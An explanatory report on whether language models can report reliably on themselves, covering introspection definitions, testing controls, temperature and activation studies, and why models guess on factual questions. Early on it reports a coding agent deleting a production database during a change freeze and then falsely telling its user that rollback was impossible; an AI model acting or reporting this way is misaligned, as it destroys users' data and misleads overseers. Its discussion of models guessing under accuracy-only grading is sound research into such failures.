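# Can language models make reliable observations about themselves and the world?

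## What does it mean for a model to be right about itself only by accident?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude write everything this way.

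Developers train a language model in stages. They first adjust the numbers inside the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a forum quarrel, but it has no settled character. In post-training, developers reward the model for the kind of answer they want, which gives it the manner of an assistant and many of its statements about itself. The trained numbers stay fixed once people start using the model, but the context and the activations vary. The context is the text the model is working on, and the activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes that text. The context often opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user may never see. The model can't look up a record of its own training, and it can't see the settings its operator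 chose unless somebody writes them into the context.

Language models often make statements about themselves, including which model they are, how sure they are of an answer, why they gave it, and sometimes what is going on inside them. Any such statement is a self-observation. To be useful, it must be specific enough that it could be wrong. "I may make mistakes" is true of any system, while "I don't know who won the 1962 Tour de France" could turn out to be false. A self-observation should also be coherent, meaning consistent with the model's other statements. A model that denies being able to open web pages and then describes the page it has just opened is not coherent. Finally, a self-observation should be reliable, meaning right across many cases and many wordings of the question. A statement can have all of these qualities and still have no connection to the fact it describes.

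### The sceptical claim

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software by itself. Despite a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. By Lemkin's account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent told him that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, and Replit's quick-start documentation, as The Stack pointed out, describes rollback as undoing database changes too. The agent also said it had deleted the database because it panicked in response to empty queries. An embarrassed junior engineer might say roughly the same, and the news reports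 contain nothing to check the explanation against.

The journalist Benj Edwards used the Replit case in an August 2025 article arguing that people should not trust chatbots to talk about themselves. The agent wrongly said that the database could not be rolled back. If Replit had never built a rollback feature for databases, the agent might well have said the same thing, and it would have been true. Nobody tested this, but the reports mention no sign that the agent checked the feature before describing it.

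The essay *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* gives an earlier, blunter version of the sceptical view: "Assuming it can explain itself gets you lies." "Confabulation" would be more accurate than "lies". It is psychologists' term for a plausible account of oneself that the speaker makes up without access to the facts and without intending to deceive. The blunt version is also weaker than it needs to be, because it covers only false explanations. A more careful sceptic holds that even the true ones are correct only by luck.

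The best argument for this is based on what training rewards. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* examines each stage of training for a point where access to itself would help a model. In the first stage, the model predicts text that people wrote, so a good model of humans helps it far more than a good model of itself. In post-training, developers generate several answers to a request and shift the model towards the ones that seem most helpful, so it helps to know what users like. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as code and proofs. Here the model does learn from its own text, and some sense of how the work is going might help. But it can get that sense without any inner view, by rereading what it has written, just as it can tell from reading a stranger's argument that the argument leads nowhere.

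The essay also notes that nearly every "I" in a model's training text refers to someone other than the model. To predict how a Reddit user will finish a comment that begins "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", the model hardly needs information about its own states. So even a model with some access to itself would have little reason to use that access in sentences that start with "I".

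The training text contains a vast number of humans describing their inner lives, plus a good deal of factual and fictional writing about AI systems. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and reported that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan allow that some of the other steps might correspond loosely to something in the network. For instance, the early choice of a rhyme scheme did influence the later lines. They still think by far the most likely explanation is that Gemini was mimicking how human writers talk. If they are right, its remark about the rhyme scheme was true only by accident.

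This is a strong argument about what to expect but a weaker one about what exists, because training on a broad task regularly produces abilities that no one set out to reward. The essay concedes that developers could probably train for introspection. Its account of post-training also has a weakness, since a model that can tell what it knows from what it doesn't will give more truthful answers, which developers do reward. The essay grants this but replies that judging one's own uncertainty takes nothing as robust as introspection. That may be true, but such a judgement is already a useful self-observation.

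### Accurate and grounded

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides most of a testable definition of "by accident" by separating two requirements. A model's description of its internal state is accurate if it matches the state. It is grounded if it causally depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded description is a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model". (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) The statement is true, but the model makes it because developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

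A model's observation about itself is accidentally correct when it is accurate but not grounded, meaning that the model would have given the same report had the fact been otherwise. A speedometer stuck at 50, for example, is accurate whenever the car happens to be doing 50. An observation can also be grounded but inaccurate. A speedometer that always reads five too high is never accurate, yet every change in its reading comes from a change in speed. If a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its real chances of being right but is always too high, it is wrong in the same way, and people can correct for the error.

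Other researchers make the same distinction, sometimes in different terms. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "faithfulness" for what this report calls accuracy, and ask whether a model's claims about itself "arise because they are true" or are merely correlations that the model learned independently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's criteria and states grounding as the counterfactual that changing the internal property would change the report.

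To apply the test, one has to decide what else changes along with the fact. If Anthropic had built Claude on another architecture, it would presumably have trained Claude to name that architecture instead. In that sense, Claude's statement that it is a transformer does depend on the fact, but only through the company's staff. It is more sensible to hold the training fixed and vary only the architecture. The model would then still call itself a transformer, because it is repeating what the staff know. This approach doesn't work for every fact. If training gave a model a certain preference, nobody can change the preference without changing the training. In that case, it matters whether developers trained the model on the statement as well as the preference, or only on the preference.

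### Four ways to arrive at a true statement

A model can come to say something true about itself by at least four routes, and the counterfactual test sorts them differently.

| Route | Example | Would the statement change if the fact did? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in description | "I am a transformer" | No, if the training stays the same |
| Inference from visible text | "My last answer was in French" | Yes, wherever the text shows the difference |
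| Inference from similar systems | "I sometimes invent references", from a model that has read about chatbots doing so | No, except where the model knows it is unusual |
| Dependence on internal state | "I'm not sure", where an internal signal of uncertainty produces the words | Yes |

The examples are simplified, and real statements often mix routes. On a plain reading, only the first and third of the four routes make a model right about itself by accident.

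The third is easy to underrate because it can be right most of the time. A model that describes itself as a typical chatbot will be right except about the ways it differs from one. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, appears to have guessed this way in two public cases. After the social network X suspended Grok's account in August 2025, users asked Grok why. It answered that it had been suspended for hate speech after accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. Musk, who is not a neutral witness, called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason, according to VICE. Some months before, someone had altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation. When asked who might have done it, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, SpaceDaily reported. Whether or not that guess was correct, any regular newspaper reader could have made it, and Grok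 needed no information about itself to do so.

Researchers disagree more seriously about inference from visible text. Comșa and Shanahan count it as introspection, citing a second experiment, on sampling temperature. The operator uses this setting to control how random the choice of each next token is, and the model cannot read its value. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At a high setting it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. These are selected examples and the model was not always right, but the temperature clearly affects the sentence, which in turn affects the model's answer. For Comșa and Shanahan, an accurate report with this kind of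 causal link is enough to count as introspection.

Lindsey rules such cases out with his third criterion, internality, which requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through the model's own output. If a model concludes from its odd earlier replies that it must have escaped its restrictions, then in his view it is reading a transcript, and anyone else with the transcript could reach the same conclusion.

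The two sides agree, or should, that a correct temperature verdict is not an accident, because the verdict changes when the temperature does. But the model reaches it without privileged access, a way of learning about itself that an outside observer with the same text does not have. Comșa and Shanahan raise a related worry. A model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so if it were given another model's conversation, it would carry on as if the words were its own. Presumably it would then report the other model's temperature. They limit the problem by having Gemini write the sentence and judge it within a single response. The lack of privileged access matters a great deal if the hope is that models can report things about themselves that nobody could work out from their output, though it hardly matters to a user who just wants to know the temperature.

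Everything a model writes depends on its activations in some way, so for a self-report to be right by more than accident, it has to depend on the particular state it describes. Even then, the model may not have registered that state before reporting it. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model writes "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then supplies "love". The report is accurate and depends on the state by an internal path, but the model registered nothing about itself until it had written the word. Lindsey therefore adds a fourth criterion, that the report must come from an internal representation of the state and not merely translate the state into words. He says that his own experiments give only indirect evidence on this point. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that every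 proposed definition, including Lindsey's, would admit mechanisms that few people would want to call introspection. That may be true, but it is an objection to the use of the word "introspection". A "love" report of this kind would still pass the counterfactual test, and someone monitoring the model could still use it.

### People confabulate too

A common reply to the sceptics is that humans do no better. The classic source, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), reviewed psychological experiments and argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer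 suggested it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why" questions by consulting a theory of what usually causes what, so when the theory happens to fit, the answer is only "incidentally correct". Researchers made the same claim about chatbots nearly half a century later. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, participants judged a person on several traits and reported how much various factors had influenced them, while observers who had only a general description guessed at the same influences. For judgements of intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98, so the participants' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. The paper also describes a human counterpart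 to Lindsey's transformer. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can state fairly well how they weigh evidence, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to their remembering the rules their teachers gave them.

The evidence on humans is less discouraging than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, such as what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. They doubted people's knowledge of the processes behind their judgements. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, suggests that in the stocking experiment, position may have made the right-hand pair look brighter to some people. Someone who then said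 "I chose them because they're the brightest" would be wrong about the brightness but right about why they chose that pair.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. People then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those statements with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlations, calculated for each person, averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat, and 0.57 when the choices were between films. Other participants, who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underrated people's self-knowledge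 partly by assuming that everyone adds up all the attributes, when only about 40 percent of the participants in their own research did.

Humans confabulate too, yet they still know some things about themselves, such as how they chose a flat. So a few fluent, false self-explanations from a model don't show that it has no self-knowledge. But the human case is no evidence that models have comparable access to themselves. Humans did well on one kind of report and badly on others, which is a reason to expect that models, if they have any self-knowledge, will have it for only some kinds of statement.

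The writer Kaj Sotala started as a sceptic and ended up close to this position. In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, he recalls why he used to dismiss anything a model said about its inner workings. Models learn from human text, so they will talk like humans whatever is going on inside. LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, claimed to have exactly human emotions and even to meditate, which is absurdly unlikely for a system so different from a human. A text predictor also seemed to have no use for inner states worth reporting. And Anthropic had found that Claude described the school method of addition when its activations showed that it had added the numbers another way.

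Several things shifted Sotala's view. Developers now train models to refuse certain requests and to disown words that someone else has put into their replies. This gives models a use for such states, which bears directly on the claim that no stage of training rewards self-access. Many of the newer self-descriptions are also modest enough to be credible. Claude once went along with a romantic scene, stopped when the physical description grew detailed, and explained that it had been fine with the build-up but "got uncomfortable" after that. Something in the network presumably did change at that point. A real capacity might even begin as imitation: a model copies the human habit of writing "but wait", the phrase tends to come before better answers, and training reinforces it until it serves the same purpose as it does for people. Sotala also cites Lindsey's experiments, in which altering Claude's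 activations sometimes changed whether Claude claimed a planted word as its own. He leaves open the separate question of whether any of this involves consciousness.

The argument here depends mostly on the experiments. Claude could have inferred its "discomfort" from the transcript, which showed exactly where it had stopped. Having a use for one kind of self-access also does not imply a general capacity; *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model trained on one introspective task should not be expected to do well at others. Sotala admits that he often can't tell the difference himself. In one conversation, Claude agreed that it knew the feeling of fiction drifting into uncomfortable territory. When he pointed out that they hadn't written any fiction, Claude immediately withdrew everything and called its remark a confabulation. The retraction should not automatically be trusted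 more than the original claim. Sotala notes that companies seem to have trained models to deny having an inner life, and that this may lead them to deny abilities they do have. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one.

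## How can a test tell self-knowledge from a lucky guess?

Asking a model about itself reveals little, because training can produce a false denial as easily as a false claim. A tester has to start with cases where the truth can be checked independently, then work out how well the model would have scored without access to that truth. Testers can do most of this with five comparisons, or controls.

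### Five controls

Some assistants have a bad habit of dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects to it. Suppose 80% of assistants have this habit. (This figure and all later numbers about the habit are invented.) A tester asks a large sample of assistants whether they have it, and every one says "yes". Then 80% of the answers are correct, even though no assistant needed to know anything about itself.

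A base-rate comparison catches this. The base rate is how often an answer is correct across all cases, which is also the score anyone can get by always giving that answer. The tester takes the score of the best constant answer as the baseline and calculates

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Skill is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect model, and negative for a model that would have done better by repeating the most common answer. Here the skill is (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0. An accuracy of 90% would give a skill of 0.5, half of the possible improvement over the baseline. It is easy to choose the wrong baseline. For example, a yes-or-no question has a baseline of 50% only if the two answers are equally common.

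A model without self-knowledge can still beat the base rate if the conversation contains clues, such as an earlier exchange in which the user objected and the model gave way. So the tester gives the same text to an observer model and asks it the same question about the first model. If the observer does as well, reading the text and knowing about chatbots in general is enough to explain the first model's answers. Nisbett and Wilson used human observers in the same way. The observer's accuracy can also serve as the baseline in the skill formula, in which case a positive result is evidence of privileged access.

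The strength of that evidence depends on how well the tester trains and informs the observer, because any model can look self-aware next to a badly informed observer. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* defines privileged access as an advantage over another model that has equivalent resources for training and answering and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. In *Looking Inward*, a study of self-prediction, the observer was also trained on the first model's actual behaviour. This control is hard to pass, but frontier models did so in *Me, Myself, and π*, predicting their own behaviour better than peer models did.

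Neither comparison reveals what the model would have said if the fact had been different, which is the difference between a grounded report and an accidentally correct one. For that, someone has to change the fact. Say a developer trains 100 copies of a model to have the habit and 100 copies not to have it, using only example conversations that never mention the habit. The tester puts the question to all 200 in a fresh conversation, so that there are no earlier replies to reread, and calculates

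tracking = P(yes | trait) − P(yes | no trait)

Here P(yes | trait) is the share of copies with the habit that say "yes", and P(yes | no trait) is the same share among copies without it. Suppose there are 100 copies in each group, and 80 of those with the habit say "yes", as do 78 of those without it. Tracking is then 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, so the reports barely depend on the habit. The copies are right 102 times out of 200, or 51%, but a tester who looked only at the copies with the habit would have counted 80% correct. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two "yes" answers, and the true tracking value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.13.

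Skill can be negative even when tracking is positive. Suppose another model underreports its faults, so that 40 of 100 copies with the habit answer "yes" and only 5 of 100 without it do. Among ordinary assistants, 80% of which have the habit, answers like these would be 51% accurate, for a skill of −1.45, but tracking would be 0.35. Taken at face value, the answers are less accurate than always guessing "yes", which would be right 80% of the time. But someone who knows about the underreporting can still learn a good deal from them, because about 97% of the "yes" answers would be true.

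A good tracking score can still mislead, because changing one fact about a model usually changes others. Training a model to give way to users might make it agreeable in general, and an agreeable model may say "yes" to any question. To check for this, the developer can use a decoy, a condition that resembles the real one but lacks the fact being tested. For example, the developer could train another 100 copies to flatter users without giving up correct answers. If those copies also say "yes", the reports track agreeableness rather than the habit of giving way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used a decoy to test models' reports of concepts planted in their activations, and several models often mistook the decoy for a planted concept.

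The tester should also repeat the question in new wordings, including some that reverse the correct answer. The same copy should give opposite answers to "Do you give way when users object?" and "Do you stick to a correct answer under pressure?" If it doesn't, some phrase in the question is probably triggering the reply. For example, one of the models that Singh and colleagues tested appeared to detect changes to its activations under one wording of the instructions but not under another.

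### Sampling temperature

The dispute over whether a model can report its own sampling temperature shows several of these controls at work. To write a token, the network first computes a score for every candidate. Software then divides each score by the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

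A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. If one candidate leads another by 2 points, it is about 55 times as likely to be the next token at a temperature of 0.5, about 7 times as likely at 1, and less than 3 times as likely at 2.

The software divides the network's scores by the temperature only after the network has computed them. Two runs of a model with the same text so far will therefore have the same activations whatever their temperatures, so the only evidence about the temperature is the words the software has already picked. The model might still interpret that evidence better than another model could. It computed the probabilities itself, so it could in principle detect that the software keeps picking words with low probabilities. A different model could only estimate those probabilities roughly.

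Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature because people have no such setting, so a model can't be copying a human's report of it. The operator also sets it anew each time, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. Their definition of introspection requires only an accurate report with a causal link to the state, so Gemini's correct judgments of the temperature behind its elephant sentences counted as introspection. They gave no success rate because their aim was to clarify a concept.

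*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and the person correctly reports a fever. A causal process links the fever to the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues would instead require a process that gives more reliable information about internal states than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could examine almost anything inside a model.

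They ran two studies on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the subject was a fictional creature. A crazy sentence written at a low temperature looks like high-temperature output, and it misled every model.

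The second study added other models as observers. Both the writer and the observers judged from a sentence whether the writer's temperature had been low (at most 0.5) or high (at least 1.5). The writer did no better than the observers, but this is hard to interpret because neither did better than chance. If both had been right 80% of the time, that would have suggested they were using the same clues. Since both failed, the sentences may have contained few clues.

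Two features of the design could have contributed. Comșa and Shanahan had picked Gemini 1.0 Pro because its output varied more with temperature than Gemini 1.5 Pro's did, and neither model was still available to Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues also ran the observers at a temperature of 0 but had each writer judge itself at its own temperature, so temperature may have garbled some of the self-reports. The finding about wording doesn't depend on either feature, and it is enough to show that these models' judgments were not reliable reports of temperature.

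### Labels made from a model's own activations

Temperature is an awkward test of whether models can read their own activations, because it affects the activations only through the text. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

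Li and colleagues ran first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour through Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. At each layer, or stage of processing, the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers averaged these lists over each sentence and combined the averaged numbers into a single score, using fixed weights. They then divided the scores into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. They gave the model a series of labelled sentences, without explaining what the labels meant, and asked it to label a new sentence.

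The weights, which researchers call a direction, determine what the label measures. One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most from sentence to sentence. The model's accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was most accurate on the moral direction, and it did better on components that accounted for more of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations but not most of them. They did not claim that the method reveals more self-monitoring than ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt.

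The caveat matters because a model could learn "immoral sentences get a 0" from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues tested for this in two ways. For the principal components, they trained a simple classifier, not a language model, on the layer-0 embeddings, the fixed list of numbers that the network assigns to each token before any processing. In effect, the classifier had only the words of the sentence and nothing that the model had computed about them. It matched or beat the model's accuracy when both had the same number of examples.

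For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral tags at random before calculating the weights. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but the model's activations still determine every label exactly, so a model that could read those activations freely should still be able to learn it. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would have scored by always giving the most common label. Li and colleagues could reply, perhaps rightly, that an arbitrary direction is an unusually hard target, since they had already found that models report only some directions well. But if the reportable directions are also the ones anybody can infer from the words, success on them is not evidence of access to activations.

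Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a label with a less obvious connection to the text. They asked the model questions whose answers it knew, but also gave it a false answer. For instance, they told it that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post, the capital of France is New York. As the model reasoned towards a final answer, they measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present in its activations. They copied the activations from one step into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model then wrote about Paris. An answer's belief dominance is roughly the share of steps and layers whose activations make the model write about that answer.

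Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the results into low, middle and high. In a new run, the model got 30 questions with their labels and had to predict the labels of others. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 54%, which they compared with a chance level of 33%. That baseline is too low, because the three labels were not equally common. They also reported macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels so that each counts equally. The models scored 0.40 to 0.46, while always giving the most common label scored only 0.17 to 0.24. So the models did learn something about the labels. However, the 0.24 implies that the most common label covered more than half of the cases in at least one set, so always giving that label would have come close to or beaten some of the models' plain accuracies.

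Singh and colleagues obtained the same data and again trained classifiers on layer-0 embeddings. This time they gave the classifiers only two names, either the subject and the false answer ("France" and "New York") or the true and false answers ("Paris" and "New York"). The classifiers had no information about who had made the false claim, or that anyone had made one. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the belief-dominance labels.

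| Method | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, from examples in its prompt | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier with subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier with true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Both classifiers do better in every column, though the gap for Llama's false answers is well within the variation between runs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels largely reflect simple properties of the names, such as how common each name is.

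The classifiers had 450 cases to learn from and the models had 30, so the comparison doesn't meet MIT CSAIL's standard of equal resources, and the table can't show that the models lacked privileged access. It does show that most of what the models got right could be inferred from two names, so their scores aren't evidence of privileged access.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have two other results that are harder to explain from the input alone. They took questions on which Llama and Gemma had different belief-dominance values and had each model predict both its own labels and the other model's. Each model predicted its own labels better. If the models were only learning a pattern from the examples, one set of labels might be easier to predict, but it would be easier for both models. Something about each model seems to have helped it predict its own labels, though not necessarily access to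 its beliefs. For example, a name that is familiar to Llama may both dominate its activations and make it more likely to answer "high".

The other result comes from changing the activations while keeping the text the same. When the researchers added activations that encoded the false answer, Gemma predicted "high" for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Adding an unrelated belief changed little, so the effect wasn't a reaction to just any disturbance. Treating the added activations as the trait gives a tracking score of 0.30. Singh and colleagues reply that Gemma may be calculating its prediction from the two names, in which case adding activations for one of them would disrupt the calculation. The experiment does establish that the reports depend on those activations. But the labels describe an earlier run in which the model answered the question, and the researchers intervened in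 the later run in which it predicted the label, so they didn't change the fact that the prediction was supposed to match.

Li and colleagues had also reported that models can control their activations by writing a new sentence that fits a given label. In September 2026, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can do this by writing something obviously kind, with no special access to itself. They had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score calculated from their activations, without explaining the score. On sentences of neutral sentiment, the measured positivity drifted upwards even when the scores were random, which would have looked like learning in a study without that control. They then compared sessions that rewarded opposite changes, measuring both the activations and the model's own verdict on the sentence. The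 difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small, and 19 of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B. Aoki and colleagues add that failing this test does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

The following month, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* that a comparably skilled outside writer could move a model's score about as far as the model itself could. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models moved their own scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is real but tiny compared with the 24 points by which one model moved its score when it could choose its own sentences.

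### How much should a test demand?

Researchers disagree partly about what a model would have to do to pass. Comșa and Shanahan require a causal link between the state and an accurate report. Song and colleagues require the model to have an advantage over any observer using the same amount of computation. Singh and colleagues agree that this kind of privileged access is necessary, but they also require what they call second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another of the model's states. They compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

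They add the extra condition because everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it relies on an internal representation of the review's tone, and nobody calls that introspection. So a label doesn't test introspection just because it was calculated from activations.

A very simple mechanism shows how far a model could get without second-order computation. It prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of some activations (their overall size) passes a threshold. If altering the activations reliably raises the norm, the reports will be right nearly every time.

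This mechanism meets Comșa and Shanahan's standard because the alteration raises the norm, the norm triggers the sentence, and the sentence is true. Whether it meets Song and colleagues' standard depends on the observer. Someone who has only the text would need a good deal of extra computation to do as well, but someone who can read the same activations can check the same number with no more computation than the model uses, so the mechanism has no advantage. Song and colleagues anticipate this kind of case, in which a model has a shortcut to the value of a single neuron, and suggest amending the definition to exclude such low-level states.

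The mechanism does not obviously meet Singh and colleagues' standard. It would work exactly the same way if it printed an unrelated sentence such as "the soup is ready". The words it prints are about the model's activations, but the part that produces those words need not represent the activations as anything, let alone as the model's own.

Singh and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to test for their condition directly, and say that philosophers don't agree on what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest some indirect evidence. A signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, perhaps to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal's supposed meaning from whatever triggers it, by finding cases where the activations' norm is high although nobody has altered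 anything, and cases where somebody has altered the activations without raising their norm.

Separating the norm from the alteration in this way amounts to a decoy test, which the simple mechanism would fail. Its reports are grounded in the norm, and they are grounded in the alteration only while the two go together. An engineer who knew this could still use the reports, as people use smoke alarms that also respond to burnt toast. The causal standard is therefore enough to decide whether a correct report was an accident, provided that the test includes cases where the fact and its usual signs don't occur together. Someone who hopes to learn from a model what its text doesn't reveal also needs Song and colleagues' standard. Second-order computation matters most for the claim that a model is aware of its own states, and current models may fall well short of that. *Emergent Introspection in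 AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models can detect that something has changed in their activations without being able to identify what, which is about as much as the threshold mechanism can do.

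## Do models know when they are right about the world?

A historian who dates a letter to "the 19th century" is less likely to be wrong than one who dates it to 4 May 1871, but the exact date is more useful if it is correct. If the historian knows only the century, a day picked at random has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of being right. How specific an answer should be depends on how much the speaker knows. A language model also has to choose how specific to be each time it answers a factual question, and to choose well it needs some estimate of its own knowledge.

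When a model says "I'm 90% sure" or "I don't know", it is making an observation about itself, and giving a date without a hedge implies one too. These observations are unusually easy to check because the tester has an answer key. A sceptic would ask whether the model would have sounded just as sure if its answer had been wrong.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, and "I don't know" would also have been acceptable.

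The explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of sentences about birthdays but none about a particular person's. Its best prediction for that person is to spread probability evenly over the 365 days. The software then picks one of those days and prints it, which produces a specific statement that is false 364 times out of 365. This happens even if the training text contains no errors.

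To make the argument precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them. They take an equal mixture of true statements and random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − two corrections

One correction is the ratio of valid answers to invalid ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining pushes this mismatch towards zero. So a model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays should get roughly 20% or more wrong when it writes its own.

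Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern and seldom come up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals come up often. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, because models have been notorious for inventing them even though publications are usually mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

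None of this makes false answers inevitable. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model can decline to answer, and post-training could teach it when to do so. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while honesty is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

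p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes how ordinary grading affects a comparison of two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the number people usually quote.

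They also told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty in advance. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, and would have done better by declining every question. A penalty of 3 made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

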